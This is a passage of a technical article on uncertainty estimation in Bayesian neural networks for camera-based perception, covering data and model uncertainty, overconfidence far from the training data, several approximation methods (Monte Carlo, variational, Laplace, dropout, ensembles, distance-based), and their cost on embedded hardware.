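| Total uncertainty (entropy of the mean) | 0.678 nats | 0.678 nats |
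| Data uncertainty (mean entropy) | 0.162 nats | 0.678 nats |
| Model uncertainty (mutual information) | 0.516 nats | 0 |

In the first column, the five entropies are 0.056, 0.098, 0.135, 0.199 and 0.325 nats, with a mean of 0.162. Each network's prediction has fairly high confidence, and about three quarters of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. A car that ran only one of them would have received a prediction with at least 90% confidence, and there is a two in five chance that the prediction would have been that nobody was there. In the second column, every network's own prediction is uncertain. Both columns have a mean confidence of 0.586, so a cutoff on the averaged confidence treats them the same way.

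*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also describes a split based on variance instead of entropy, in which data uncertainty is the mean of p(1 − p) and model uncertainty is the variance of p across the networks. For the glare image these are 0.039 and 0.203, so model uncertainty makes up 84% of the total, compared with 76% when using entropy.

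Model uncertainty and data uncertainty call for different responses. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues give the example of an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar, where a person or a better model could help. If the object is hidden, a person looking at the same picture can't help, and a new picture is needed. Glare doesn't fit neatly into either case. A network not trained on glare may show strong disagreement on a washed-out frame, and training on glare would reduce it. But if the frame shows no trace of the pedestrian, that training would only turn model uncertainty into data uncertainty, and the total would stay high.

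### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the split between data and model uncertainty on ImageNet with a pretrained convolutional network. It compared twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. For every method, the rank correlation between the two uncertainties was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

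Some correlation between data uncertainty and model uncertainty is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training set. Using a related split, the team estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They reached 0.15 by measuring the two uncertainties separately instead of splitting one number. For data uncertainty they used the output of a standard network, and for model uncertainty the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The results overstate how well this pairing handles corrupted images, because the Mahalanobis detector was trained on the same corruptions, at the same severity, as the test used. Its lead disappeared at the next level of severity.

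In a version revised in February 2026, De Jong and colleagues replied that correlation alone doesn't show failure, because even two perfect measures would be correlated if ambiguous images also tended to be unfamiliar. They proposed changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise model uncertainty without changing data uncertainty, and shuffling some of the training labels should do the reverse.

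For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information passed because its correlation with the errors caused by shuffled labels was only 0.015. Mean entropy failed because its correlation with the errors caused by training set size was 0.947. An ensemble that started from shared pretrained weights did far worse. Its three members hardly disagreed, and both cross-correlations were above 0.9. De Jong and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains part of the 2024 result.

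This last finding is probably the most useful for someone building a perception system. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times is common and takes little compute, but the copies may be too alike for their disagreement to be informative. The reply does not establish how the split between data and model uncertainty behaves in fog. Its experiments shuffled labels, which leaves the images unchanged, while fog removes evidence from them. They also measured averages over whole datasets rather than the right split for a single image. *An Isotropic Approach* also cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues in which existing measures of model uncertainty became almost random once data uncertainty was more than trivial, as it would be in thick fog.

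### What a handful of networks cannot express

Part of the problem is mathematical. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed that with N sampled networks, the two parts of the uncertainty constrain each other whenever the mean entropy is at most log(2)/N. For five networks, this threshold is 0.139 nats, just below the 0.162 in the glare example.

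Suppose four of five networks are certain that there is no pedestrian and the fifth gives a 10% probability that there is one. The total uncertainty is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is mean entropy and 0.033 is mutual information. With two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total has a lower mean entropy, so mutual information can be at most about a third of that total. For more classes this is a conjecture, which simulations support. When the networks are nearly certain, the formula therefore attributes most of the remaining uncertainty to the data, whatever its real source.

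A small sample of networks also underestimates mutual information on average, because the sample's mean is closer to the sampled networks than the mean of the whole posterior is. The team corrected for this with the standard jackknife method, which leaves out one network at a time and extrapolates from how the estimate changes. The correction can overshoot when there are few networks. For the glare image, it raises total uncertainty from 0.678 to 0.786 nats, which exceeds 0.693, the maximum possible for two classes.

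The share of mutual information in the total uncertainty also depends on network size. It fell to about 20% when Christensen and colleagues moved from networks with 4 million weights to networks with 41 million, even though the larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting unknown classes. If an engineer sets an alarm threshold on mutual information for a small network, the alarm may trigger much less often after an upgrade to a larger one.

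### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Other critics object to the measure itself. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a learner with no information, so that every pedestrian probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Model uncertainty should be highest in this case. But the mean entropy over that range is 0.5 nats, which leaves 0.193 for mutual information. If half the networks are certain of a pedestrian and half are certain of none, mutual information is 0.693, more than three times as high, even though this learner has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1.

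The same team points out that data uncertainty can't be reliable while model uncertainty is high, because the networks whose entropies are averaged may all misjudge how ambiguous the image is. In the glare example, the data uncertainty of 0.162 nats is the mean entropy of five networks, at least two of which are badly wrong.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that mutual information conflicts with a common textbook definition of model uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. In Young's counterexample, a hidden coin flip decides the label in one region of the input space, and all the training data come from another region, where the coin has no influence. Mutual information for the first region stays at log 2 however much data arrives from the second, but a single labelled example from the first region reduces it to zero.

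A fleet that records only on clear days has much the same problem with fog. If a small share of the training data does show fog, the uncertainty eventually falls, but the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one frame in a thousand shows fog, the fleet would need about a thousand times as many frames as it would if it recorded only in fog.

Young also found that the disagreement in a deep ensemble can reflect how engineers trained it rather than what the data leave undetermined. In the two-feature example, when both features always have the same strength, training changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Doubling the scale of the random starting weights therefore doubles the spread of that difference across the ensemble, with no change in the data. The width of the prior has the same effect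 in a Bayesian network. The amount of disagreement in fog therefore depends partly on an engineer's choice, and only tests on labelled foggy images can show whether that choice was good.

The uncertainty estimates can still be useful. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ImageNet and found that the model uncertainty of a deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network at recognising images far from the training data. The single network was highly competitive at choosing which ordinary images to leave unclassified, a task for which they used total uncertainty. An engineer who only needs to know whether to trust a prediction can use total uncertainty and avoid the dispute over its parts.

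### Why averaging keeps confidence below 100%

Averaging over weights also changes the network's confidence far from the training data, where a standard ReLU network approaches 100% confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses this effect for two classes with a Gaussian distribution over the weights.

With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)], where z is the gap between the logits. Start with a network in which only the last layer has uncertain weights. Let φ be the list of features entering that layer, μ the mean of its weights and Σ their covariance, a table of how much the weights vary and how they vary together. The gap z is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too, with

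mean m = μ·φ and variance s² = φᵀΣφ

The prediction is the average of σ(z) over this distribution. It has no exact formula, but the logistic curve closely resembles a cumulative Gaussian curve, for which the average is easy to calculate. This "probit approximation" gives

p(first class) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

A larger spread s moves the probability towards 50% but never past it, because the sign of m doesn't change. Averaging in this way therefore doesn't change the predicted class. A network that wrongly classifies a pedestrian as empty road will still do so, but with less confidence.

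Now multiply the input by a growing factor α. As in the proof for standard networks, the ray ends up in a single region where the features grow in proportion to α, apart from constants that soon cease to matter. The mean becomes αm₁ and the standard deviation αs₁, where m₁ and s₁ are their values per unit of scale. For large α, the 1 under the square root is negligible and α cancels:

σ( αm₁ / √(1 + πα²s₁²/8) ) → σ( m₁ / (s₁√(π/8)) )

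With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 per unit of scale, confidence develops as follows:

| Scale of the input | Standard network | Average over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 88.9% |
| 20 | almost exactly 100% | 89.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 89.4% |

The average confidence has a ceiling because, far out on the ray, nearly every sampled network gives one of the two classes a probability near 1. The average is then the share of networks that predict the leading class. For a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, that share is 90.9%, and the approximation comes within two percentage points of it.

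The argument is almost the same if every layer has uncertain weights. Kristiadi and colleagues replace the network with its best linear approximation around the mean weights. The output's sensitivity to each weight then grows in proportion to α, and so does the output's standard deviation. Any Gaussian with some spread in every direction puts an upper limit on confidence, even if it approximates the posterior poorly, so low confidence on extreme inputs is not evidence that the engineers computed the posterior well.

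### A ceiling can still be too high

The limit depends on the ratio of m₁ to s₁. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.2 instead of 1.5, the limit would be above 99.9999%, which is no more useful to a vehicle than 100%. The standard deviation would have to be about 7.9, almost four times the mean, to lower the limit to 60%.

In the experiments, the Bayesian treatment sharply lowered confidence on noise in one case and barely changed it in another. It used a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of an already trained network, and applied it to the last layer only. On random noise multiplied by 2,000, the mean confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, while that of an MNIST network went from 100.0% to 99.9%. Applying the approximation to all layers gave 55.6% for MNIST and 61.8% for CIFAR-10, so neither version produced the lower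 confidence on both datasets. The proof covers only two classes, so the evidence for ten classes comes from these experiments.

A drawback of the method was that it also lowered confidence on familiar images. In a test with two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, mean confidence on scaled noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. On ordinary test images it fell from 96.3% to 76.4%, although the method does not change the predicted classes. The team had chosen the width of the prior by rewarding high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on uniform noise, so the test on scaled noise was fairly favorable to the method.

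The gains were smaller on images that a camera could take. With the last-layer method, the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers and from 97.1% to 92.8% on its own test images. The theorem doesn't explain the improvement on house numbers, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit.

### The later remedy

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig returned to the problem the same year in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) and traced the ceiling to the finite number of ReLU units. This makes the variance of the logit grow with the square of the input's scale, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. If the variance grew with the cube, the standard deviation would grow faster than the mean, and confidence would fall to 1/K for K classes.

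One remedy for overconfidence far from the training data adds a random function to each logit. This function has a mean of zero and is equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units spread outwards from the training data. For a single input value x, measured from the centre of the data, its variance is σ₀²|x|³/3, where the engineer sets σ₀. For an image, the method averages this variance over all the pixels. The function is negligible near the centre and leaves the mean logits unchanged everywhere, so engineers can add it to a trained Bayesian network without retraining.

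In the running example, suppose the addition contributes a variance of 0.1 times the cube of the scale. Confidence is then 82% at scale 20, 71% at scale 100 and 58% at scale 1,000, and it continues to fall slowly toward 50% as the scale grows.

The formula adds more variance the further pixel values lie from the centre of the data, so it suits overexposed frames better than foggy ones. Fog moves pixels towards the centre, so the basic version would add less variance to a foggy image than to a clear one. Kristiadi and colleagues also describe an extension that applies the same function to the network's internal features, to improve uncertainty closer to the training data. This can help in fog only if fog moves those features away from their usual range, and features that only grow weaker move in the opposite direction.

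## Choosing and building a workable approximation

Engineers can approximate the posterior in several ways, but the methods that need less computation can lose the disagreement on unfamiliar images that made the Bayesian approach attractive. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the most computation, and researchers judge the other methods against it.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

This method treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is −log[p(D | w) p(w)]. The unknown denominator p(D) only shifts the whole landscape up or down, so the method works without it. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample.

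Each step requires computing the slope of the landscape by running the network forwards and backwards on the whole training set. The steps introduce small errors, so the program compares the total energy (height plus half the squared momentum) at the start and end of the path. It accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(start energy − end energy)) and otherwise records the starting position again. The program discards the settings recorded during a warm-up period, and those recorded afterwards approach a sample from the posterior.

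Each recorded sample is a complete network that the engineer has to store, and each prediction needs one forward pass through every stored network. The main settings are the step size, the number of steps per path, and the lengths of the warm-up and the run. The program rejects most of its proposals if the steps are too large, and needs a lot of computation to move a short distance if they are too small.

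In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) found that drawing 50 samples after 100 warm-up rounds took about a hundred times as much arithmetic as fitting a variational approximation, the method described next. The networks tested had only a few thousand weights.

Klein also compared the two on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar images. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units and similar accuracy, at 95.8% and 96.6%. Klein compared their uncertainty using AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.99 and the variational network 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. The variational network did respond to the clothing, but often with data uncertainty instead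 of model uncertainty.

A neural network that processes a car's camera images is far too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An engineer can still run it on a smaller network with smaller images, then check whether a method that needs less computation gives a similar spread of predictions on foggy images.

### Variational inference with Bayes by Backprop

Variational inference turns sampling into optimisation. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions over the weights, and training looks for the member q closest to the posterior. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) gave each weight its own Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ = log(1 + exp ρ), which is positive for every ρ. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, repeats four steps:

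1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Run the training images and compute the cost log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
4. Adjust every μ and ρ in the direction that lowers the cost.

The average of the first two terms of the cost function over many draws measures how far q is from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean 0.5 adds 1.93 nats if its standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.44 nats if it is 0.5. Training therefore widens each weight's distribution until the predictions on the training images worsen too much.

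The engineer trains and stores two numbers per weight, twice as many as in a standard network. Each prediction needs several passes through the network, each with newly sampled weights. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) uses 16 passes in one benchmark, and Klein considers 30 the minimum for a meaningful uncertainty estimate.

The prior's share of the loss applies to the whole training set, so if the engineer divides the images into M batches, each batch should include 1/M of it. Without this division, the prior is M times too strong. Blundell and colleagues preferred to assign about half of this share to the first batch and progressively less to later ones. Klein raised its weight gradually from 0 to 0.25 over 1,000 rounds of training, which made training less sensitive to its starting point. But stopping at 0.25 also narrows the resulting distribution as if every training image had appeared four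 times.

A more basic fault comes from treating the weights as independent. In the earlier example with a leg-like shape and a sharp outline, clear images fixed the sum of the two weights *a* and *b* at about 4 but barely constrained their difference. Suppose the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the direction in which both weights rise together, and 2 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Each weight alone then has a standard deviation of 1.42. Independent Gaussians can't represent this long, thin shape, and variational inference's closest fit has a standard deviation of only 0.14 for each weight.

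If fog hides the outline, only *a* still matters. Averaging over the true posterior then gives a confidence of about 82%, while averaging over the independent Gaussians gives 88%, the same as the MAP network. With the Gaussians, the engineer runs many forward passes for almost no benefit.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation gets the width of its Gaussian from the landscape around the trained weights. The landscape there looks like a bowl, and its curvature indicates how far a weight can move before the fit gets worse. In formula form,

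q(w) = Gaussian with mean w_MAP and covariance H⁻¹

where H, the Hessian, is the table of curvatures of −log p(w | D) at w_MAP. For a single weight, a curvature of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2, and a curvature of 0.25 gives 2.

For a network with 25 million weights, H would have 625 trillion entries and take up 2.5 petabytes at four bytes each. A last layer with 512 features and ten classes has only 5,120 weights, so H for that layer takes up 105 megabytes. A Kronecker factorisation reduces this to about one megabyte by approximating H with one matrix for the features and another for the classes. Keeping only the diagonal uses even less memory, but it ignores correlations between weights, as independent Gaussians do, and gives the same 0.14 in the fog example.

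*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) lists other weaknesses. The bowl describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, while other good settings may lie along a curved valley. The Hessian of a large network also often has directions with zero or negative curvature, for which no Gaussian exists. Software usually replaces the Hessian with a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvatures, and adds the curvature of the prior. The width of the prior then determines the spread wherever the data provide no information, so it is the setting to check first.

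A last-layer version needs one pass through the convolutional layers. The program then either applies a formula such as the probit approximation or samples the last layer repeatedly, which takes little compute. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses 20 such samples with a Kronecker factorisation on CIFAR-10. However, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that this version ignores model uncertainty in the features. If fog turns the features of a pedestrian into those of an empty road, all the sampled last layers receive the same misleading features.

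Fitting the approximation can also be slow. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a diagonal last-layer fit for a robot controller with 550 million weights took about five hours on a desktop graphics card. Two separately trained controllers took less time to train and gave uncertainties that tracked the robot's success rate much better. The diagonal simplification may partly explain that result.

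### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training images. During training, it sets each unit to zero with a fixed probability, often 10% or 20%, with a new random choice for each image. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network T times and averages the softmax outputs. The formulas for total, data and model uncertainty then apply to these T predictions as they would to predictions from T sampled networks.

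Dropout is attractive largely because the engineer trains and stores only one ordinary network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout before every layer of weights, plus weight decay, is a form of variational inference. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. In the approximating distribution, the weights leaving a unit are either all at their trained values or all at zero.

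The theory also links settings that engineers tend to choose separately. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle, the weight decay λ should satisfy

λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l sets the width of the prior, N is the number of training images and τ is the inverse of the noise variance in the answers. If N doubles, λ should halve, because leaving it unchanged implicitly changes the prior or the assumed noise.

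Averaging more passes gives a steadier result. If the pedestrian probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 10 passes has a standard error of 0.095, compared with 0.042 for 50 passes. Reusing the same T patterns of dropped units for every frame avoids flicker, because the average then changes only when the image does. Putting the whole network into training mode turns dropout on, but it also makes batch normalisation rescale each image according to the other images in the batch.

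### What dropout and simple Gaussians miss

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Let h_i(x) be the output of hidden unit i, w_i its weight in the logit, and r the probability of dropping a unit. If the program scales up the surviving units to compensate, the variance of the logit z is

Var[z(x)] = [r / (1 − r)] Σ w_i² h_i(x)², summed over all hidden units i

The number of training images does not appear in this formula. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.04 to a logit of 4. With 10% dropout, the logit's standard deviation is 0.13. If four units contribute 1 each instead, it is 0.67. Both figures are the same whether the network learned those weights from a thousand images or a million. A posterior standard deviation, by contrast, typically shrinks tenfold when the data grow a hundredfold. Osband raised this objection in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016).

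Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, give the opposing intuition. Networks develop redundant representations of common images, so losing a few units changes little, while rare images lack this redundancy, much like the contrast between 100 units and four. This is a reason to expect more spread on rare images, but it doesn't link the size of the spread to the amount of data. Tuning the dropout rate on held-out images corrects the overall scale of the spread, though a single rate can't be right for every kind of image.

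The formula also implies that the variance can be too small between clusters of data. The square of a ReLU's output is flat at zero and then curves upwards, so the sum is convex. Along a straight line between two inputs, the variance can never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. Simple models of fog blend the scene with uniform grey, so a clear image and its foggier versions lie on a straight line. If the training set contains clear days and dense fog but nothing in between, and the variance is small at both ends, it must also be small in thin mist.

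Foong and colleagues proved these limits for networks with one hidden layer in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They found a similar, looser limit for independent Gaussian weights. They also proved that deeper networks have approximate distributions with more uncertainty in the gap, but in their experiments variational training could still fail to find them. Exact inference did not appear to understate uncertainty there, so they attributed the problem to the approximation rather than the Bayesian model.

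### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train M standard networks, each with different random initial weights and a different order of training images, and average their softmax outputs. Training time, storage and the number of forward passes all grow in proportion to M. Ensembles commonly have three to five members, but Klein needed about ten for stable results on a small test problem. The initial weights have to be separate for each member because copies of one pretrained network may give nearly the same outputs.

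An ensemble takes a lot of computation to train, but it can be quick to run. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) modelled the forces between atoms with five-member ensembles and with variational networks that drew 20 samples. The ensemble took 0.03 seconds to make predictions for the test set, while the variational networks took 0.64 to 0.71 seconds.

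Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble of separately trained networks counts as a Bayesian method. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov argued that it does, because it approximates the average prediction over the posterior. They reasoned that separately trained networks tend to end up in different regions of good weights, and that a few predictions from different regions can approximate this average better than many from around a single solution. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Izmailov and others, supports this view. Its ensembles made predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference did.

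The objection is that nothing in the training makes the share of networks in a region match that region's posterior probability. For example, if only the last layer of each network is trained, on fixed features and with weight decay, there is one best solution and all the networks arrive at the same weights. The ensemble then shows no disagreement, even if ten training images leave the posterior very wide, and adding more networks wouldn't help. Young's finding that disagreement can depend on the scale of the random starting weights also supports this objection.

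One response is to add a term to the training that pushes the ensemble members' predictions apart, as D'Angelo and Fortuin do in work that Klein describes. They apply the term to predictions rather than to weights because two networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function. Klein's group uses a variant that needs less computation, in which ten last layers share one set of convolutional layers.

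The critics seem right that an ordinary ensemble is not a sample from the posterior, so agreement among four of five networks doesn't imply an 80% posterior probability. The ensemble can still be a good approximation to the average prediction, which is what a vehicle uses.

### Measuring distance in a single pass

Some methods skip the average over weights and instead measure how far an image lies from the training data. They compare the features before the last layer, but an ordinary network may give an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one. To reduce this risk, two well-known methods, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), limit how much each layer can stretch distances and use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

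If the layer's own contribution stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, the distance between two images after the skip connection is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it was. After ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum is about a thousandth of the original distance. This guarantee is weak, so the method relies on networks preserving distances better than the worst case.

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with distance from the training features, and uses that variance to lower the confidence. The engineer must train the network this way from the start and store an extra covariance matrix. DDU keeps the ordinary last layer. After training, it passes the training set through the network once more and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. At test time, a low density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar image, and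 the entropy of the softmax output measures data uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that a single feature has values clustered around 0 for one class and 10 for a second, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a value of 20, a standard classifier is almost 100% confident in the second class. The feature density there is only exp(−50) of its peak, so DDU flags the input.

On Dirty-MNIST, Klein reports an AUROC of 0.998 for DDU in separating clothing from clear digits, 0.990 for an ensemble of five and 0.947 for SNGP. The ensemble and SNGP did worse at separating clothing from ambiguous digits, scoring 0.939 and 0.739, while DDU scored above 0.999. DDU's results are impressive for a single pass, but clothing looks very different from digits. If fog makes a pedestrian's features match those of an empty road, DDU will not flag the image as unfamiliar.

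### Passing sensor noise through the network

Unlike these methods, the one from Loquercio and colleagues uses what the engineer already knows about the camera. It starts from the camera's noise level, which a data sheet or a calibration can supply, and calculates how that noise affects the output. It combines this calculation with Monte Carlo dropout and needs no retraining.

The first step replaces every number in the network with a mean and a variance. The vertical-edge filter has −1, 0 and 1 in each row, so six of its nine weights are non-zero. If every pixel has a noise variance of 2, the value the team assumed for a car's camera, the variance of the filter's response is 6 × 2 = 12 and the standard deviation is about 3.5. That is 0.6% of the clear edge's response of 570, but 4% of the foggy edge's response of 90.

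A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its output is not Gaussian even when its input is. Assumed density filtering replaces that output distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For example, a Gaussian response with mean 0 and variance 12 becomes one with mean 1.38 and variance 4.1. The program repeats this through all the layers, treating the values in each layer as independent.

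Next, the program runs this modified network T times with dropout. Pass t gives an output mean μ_t and a noise variance v_t, and the total is

total variance = (1/T) Σ [v_t + (μ_t − μ̄)²], where μ̄ is the average of the μ_t

Suppose three passes give steering angles of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.06 radians, with noise variances of 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.0005. The data part of the uncertainty is the mean of the noise variances, 0.0005, and the model part is the variance of the three angles, about 0.0011. They add up to 0.0016, so the prediction's standard deviation is 0.04 radians. For a network trained without dropout, the team tries 20 dropout rates and keeps the one that best fits the errors on labelled data.

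They compared the framework with dropout alone, with noise propagation alone, and with a method by Kendall and Gal that trains the network to output its own noise variance. The negative log-likelihood in the table penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, so lower values are better.

| Task | Dropout alone | Noise propagation alone | Learned noise variance | Combined framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
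| Steering angle | −0.72 | −0.89 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Future motion of objects | 6.96 | 5.74 | 5.28 | 4.07 |
| CIFAR-10 classification | 4.79 | 15.2 | did not converge | 2.65 |

The 23% improvement "in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a gain in log-likelihood, measured by a score that fell from 5.28 to 4.07 (lower is better). Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose much less, from 93.2% with dropout alone to 94.0%. On steering, the learned variance slightly improved the uncertainty estimates but increased the error in the angle from 0.09 to 0.11.

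In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Segú, Loquercio and Scaramuzza (2019) compare the frames with the most and least certain steering predictions. The model part of the uncertainty was about 800 times as large for the least certain prediction, and the data part about 16 times as large. The frame behind that prediction showed a sharp turn, which is rare in the training data.

The team also tested a fallback on a simulated quadrotor. A small network corrected the flight model for drag, and the controller ignored the correction whenever its uncertainty exceeded five times the average. This reduced the tracking error by 8% on a figure-of-eight path and 2% on a circle. The network's inputs were speeds and accelerations, so the test does not show how well the fallback would work with camera images.

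The noise model suits random sensor noise but few other faults. A variance of 2 means a standard deviation of 1.4 grey levels, so a dead pixel reading 0 is 71 standard deviations below surrounding pixels that read 100. Under glare, a saturated pixel reads a steady 255 with almost no random noise, although its true brightness is unknown. The mathematics allows a much larger variance for dead or saturated pixels, but Loquercio and colleagues assumed one variance for the whole image.

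### What the passes cost on embedded hardware

*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) gives a realistic starting point. On a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots, a fruit detector took about 6.2 milliseconds per image after the team had compiled it for the chip at reduced precision. The uncompiled version took 29 milliseconds. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33.3 milliseconds. If each pass takes 6.2 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, the delays are:

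| Passes | Delay | Frames arriving meanwhile | Distance travelled at 30 m/s | Delay if only the last tenth of the network repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 ms | 0.2 | 0.2 m | 6.2 ms |
| 10 | 62 ms | 1.9 | 1.9 m | 12 ms |
| 50 | 310 ms | 9.3 | 9.3 m | 37 ms |

The computer can run five full passes between two frames. With ten, it has to skip every second frame, and with 50 it can process only about three frames per second. Without compilation, ten passes would take 290 milliseconds. Loquercio and colleagues used 20 passes, which ran at about 10 images per second, and more passes improved their estimates only slightly.

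Repeating only the later layers takes much less time than repeating the whole network, but it treats the earlier features as certain. Klein's variant with ten versions of the last layer took 7.9 milliseconds to process a batch of 128 small images on an ARM Cortex-A72 processor, while ten full networks took 81.7 milliseconds. A single standard network took 8.2 milliseconds, so the extra layers added almost no time.

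Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run at the same time, which would leave the delay unchanged. That requires spare capacity. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), one network on a Jetson Orin NX took 0.18 seconds per image. Running staggered copies gave more frequent results but increased the average delay and used nearly all the memory and computing power.

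Klein also tested a "probabilistic forward pass", which sends the means and variances of both weights and signals through the network once. It took 10 milliseconds to process ten small images on the Cortex-A72, compared with 1,196 for a variational network with 30 samples. This 119-fold difference overstates the method's advantage, because the sampling version ran in uncompiled research software. Thirty passes through the compiled standard network would take about 23 milliseconds, so a well-implemented sampler might be only two or three times slower than the single pass. The single pass also underestimated mutual information by about 44% in an artificial case with high model uncertainty.

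Software now makes it fairly easy to try several methods on the same network. For example, the probly package by Hofman and colleagues can insert random layers into an existing model or duplicate it to form an ensemble. The table gives a starting point for choosing which methods to try.

| Method | What to train and store | Work per prediction | Settings to check | Main weakness | When to try it |
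|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One full network per sample | One pass per sample | Step size, path length, warm-up | Far too slow for large networks | As a reference on a small copy of the problem |
| Bayes by Backprop | One network with two numbers per weight | About 15 to 30 passes | Prior, starting spread, weight of the prior's cost | Ignores links between weights | When you can retrain and tune carefully |
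| Last-layer Laplace | An existing network plus a covariance table | One pass plus cheap sampling or a formula | Prior width, form of the table | Treats the features as certain | When retraining is impossible |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | About 10 to 50 passes, fewer layers if only the end repeats | Dropout rate and position, number of passes | Spread need not shrink with more data | As a quick first test |
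| Deep ensemble | Three to ten separate networks | One pass per network | Number of members, separate starts | Cost of training and memory | When five passes fit the time limit |
| SNGP | One specially trained network plus a covariance matrix | One pass | Limit on stretching, width of the Gaussian process | Depends on features that preserve distance | When time is short and you can retrain |
| DDU | One network plus a Gaussian per class | One pass | Limit on stretching, choice of feature layer | Misses damage that imitates a familiar class | When unknown objects are the main concern |
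| Sensor-noise framework | An existing network, converted to means and variances | About 20 more expensive passes | Noise level, dropout rate | Assumes independent Gaussian noise | When you know the sensor's noise well |

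## Checking the prior before trusting the network on corrupted images

A closer approximation to the posterior can make a network less accurate on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest level of pixelation, a Bayesian network classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a MAP network with the same architecture. On clean images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over 5 percentage points. Izmailov and colleagues traced much of this reversal to the prior.

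### Ahead on clean images, behind on damaged ones

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample that network, a 20-layer ResNet. Each of the 720 sampled networks took about an hour on a cluster of 512 specialised chips. The team also tried methods that need less computation, including Langevin sampling, which uses random subsets of the training images and so distorts the samples. The table compares accuracy on clean images with average accuracy over all types and levels of corruption.

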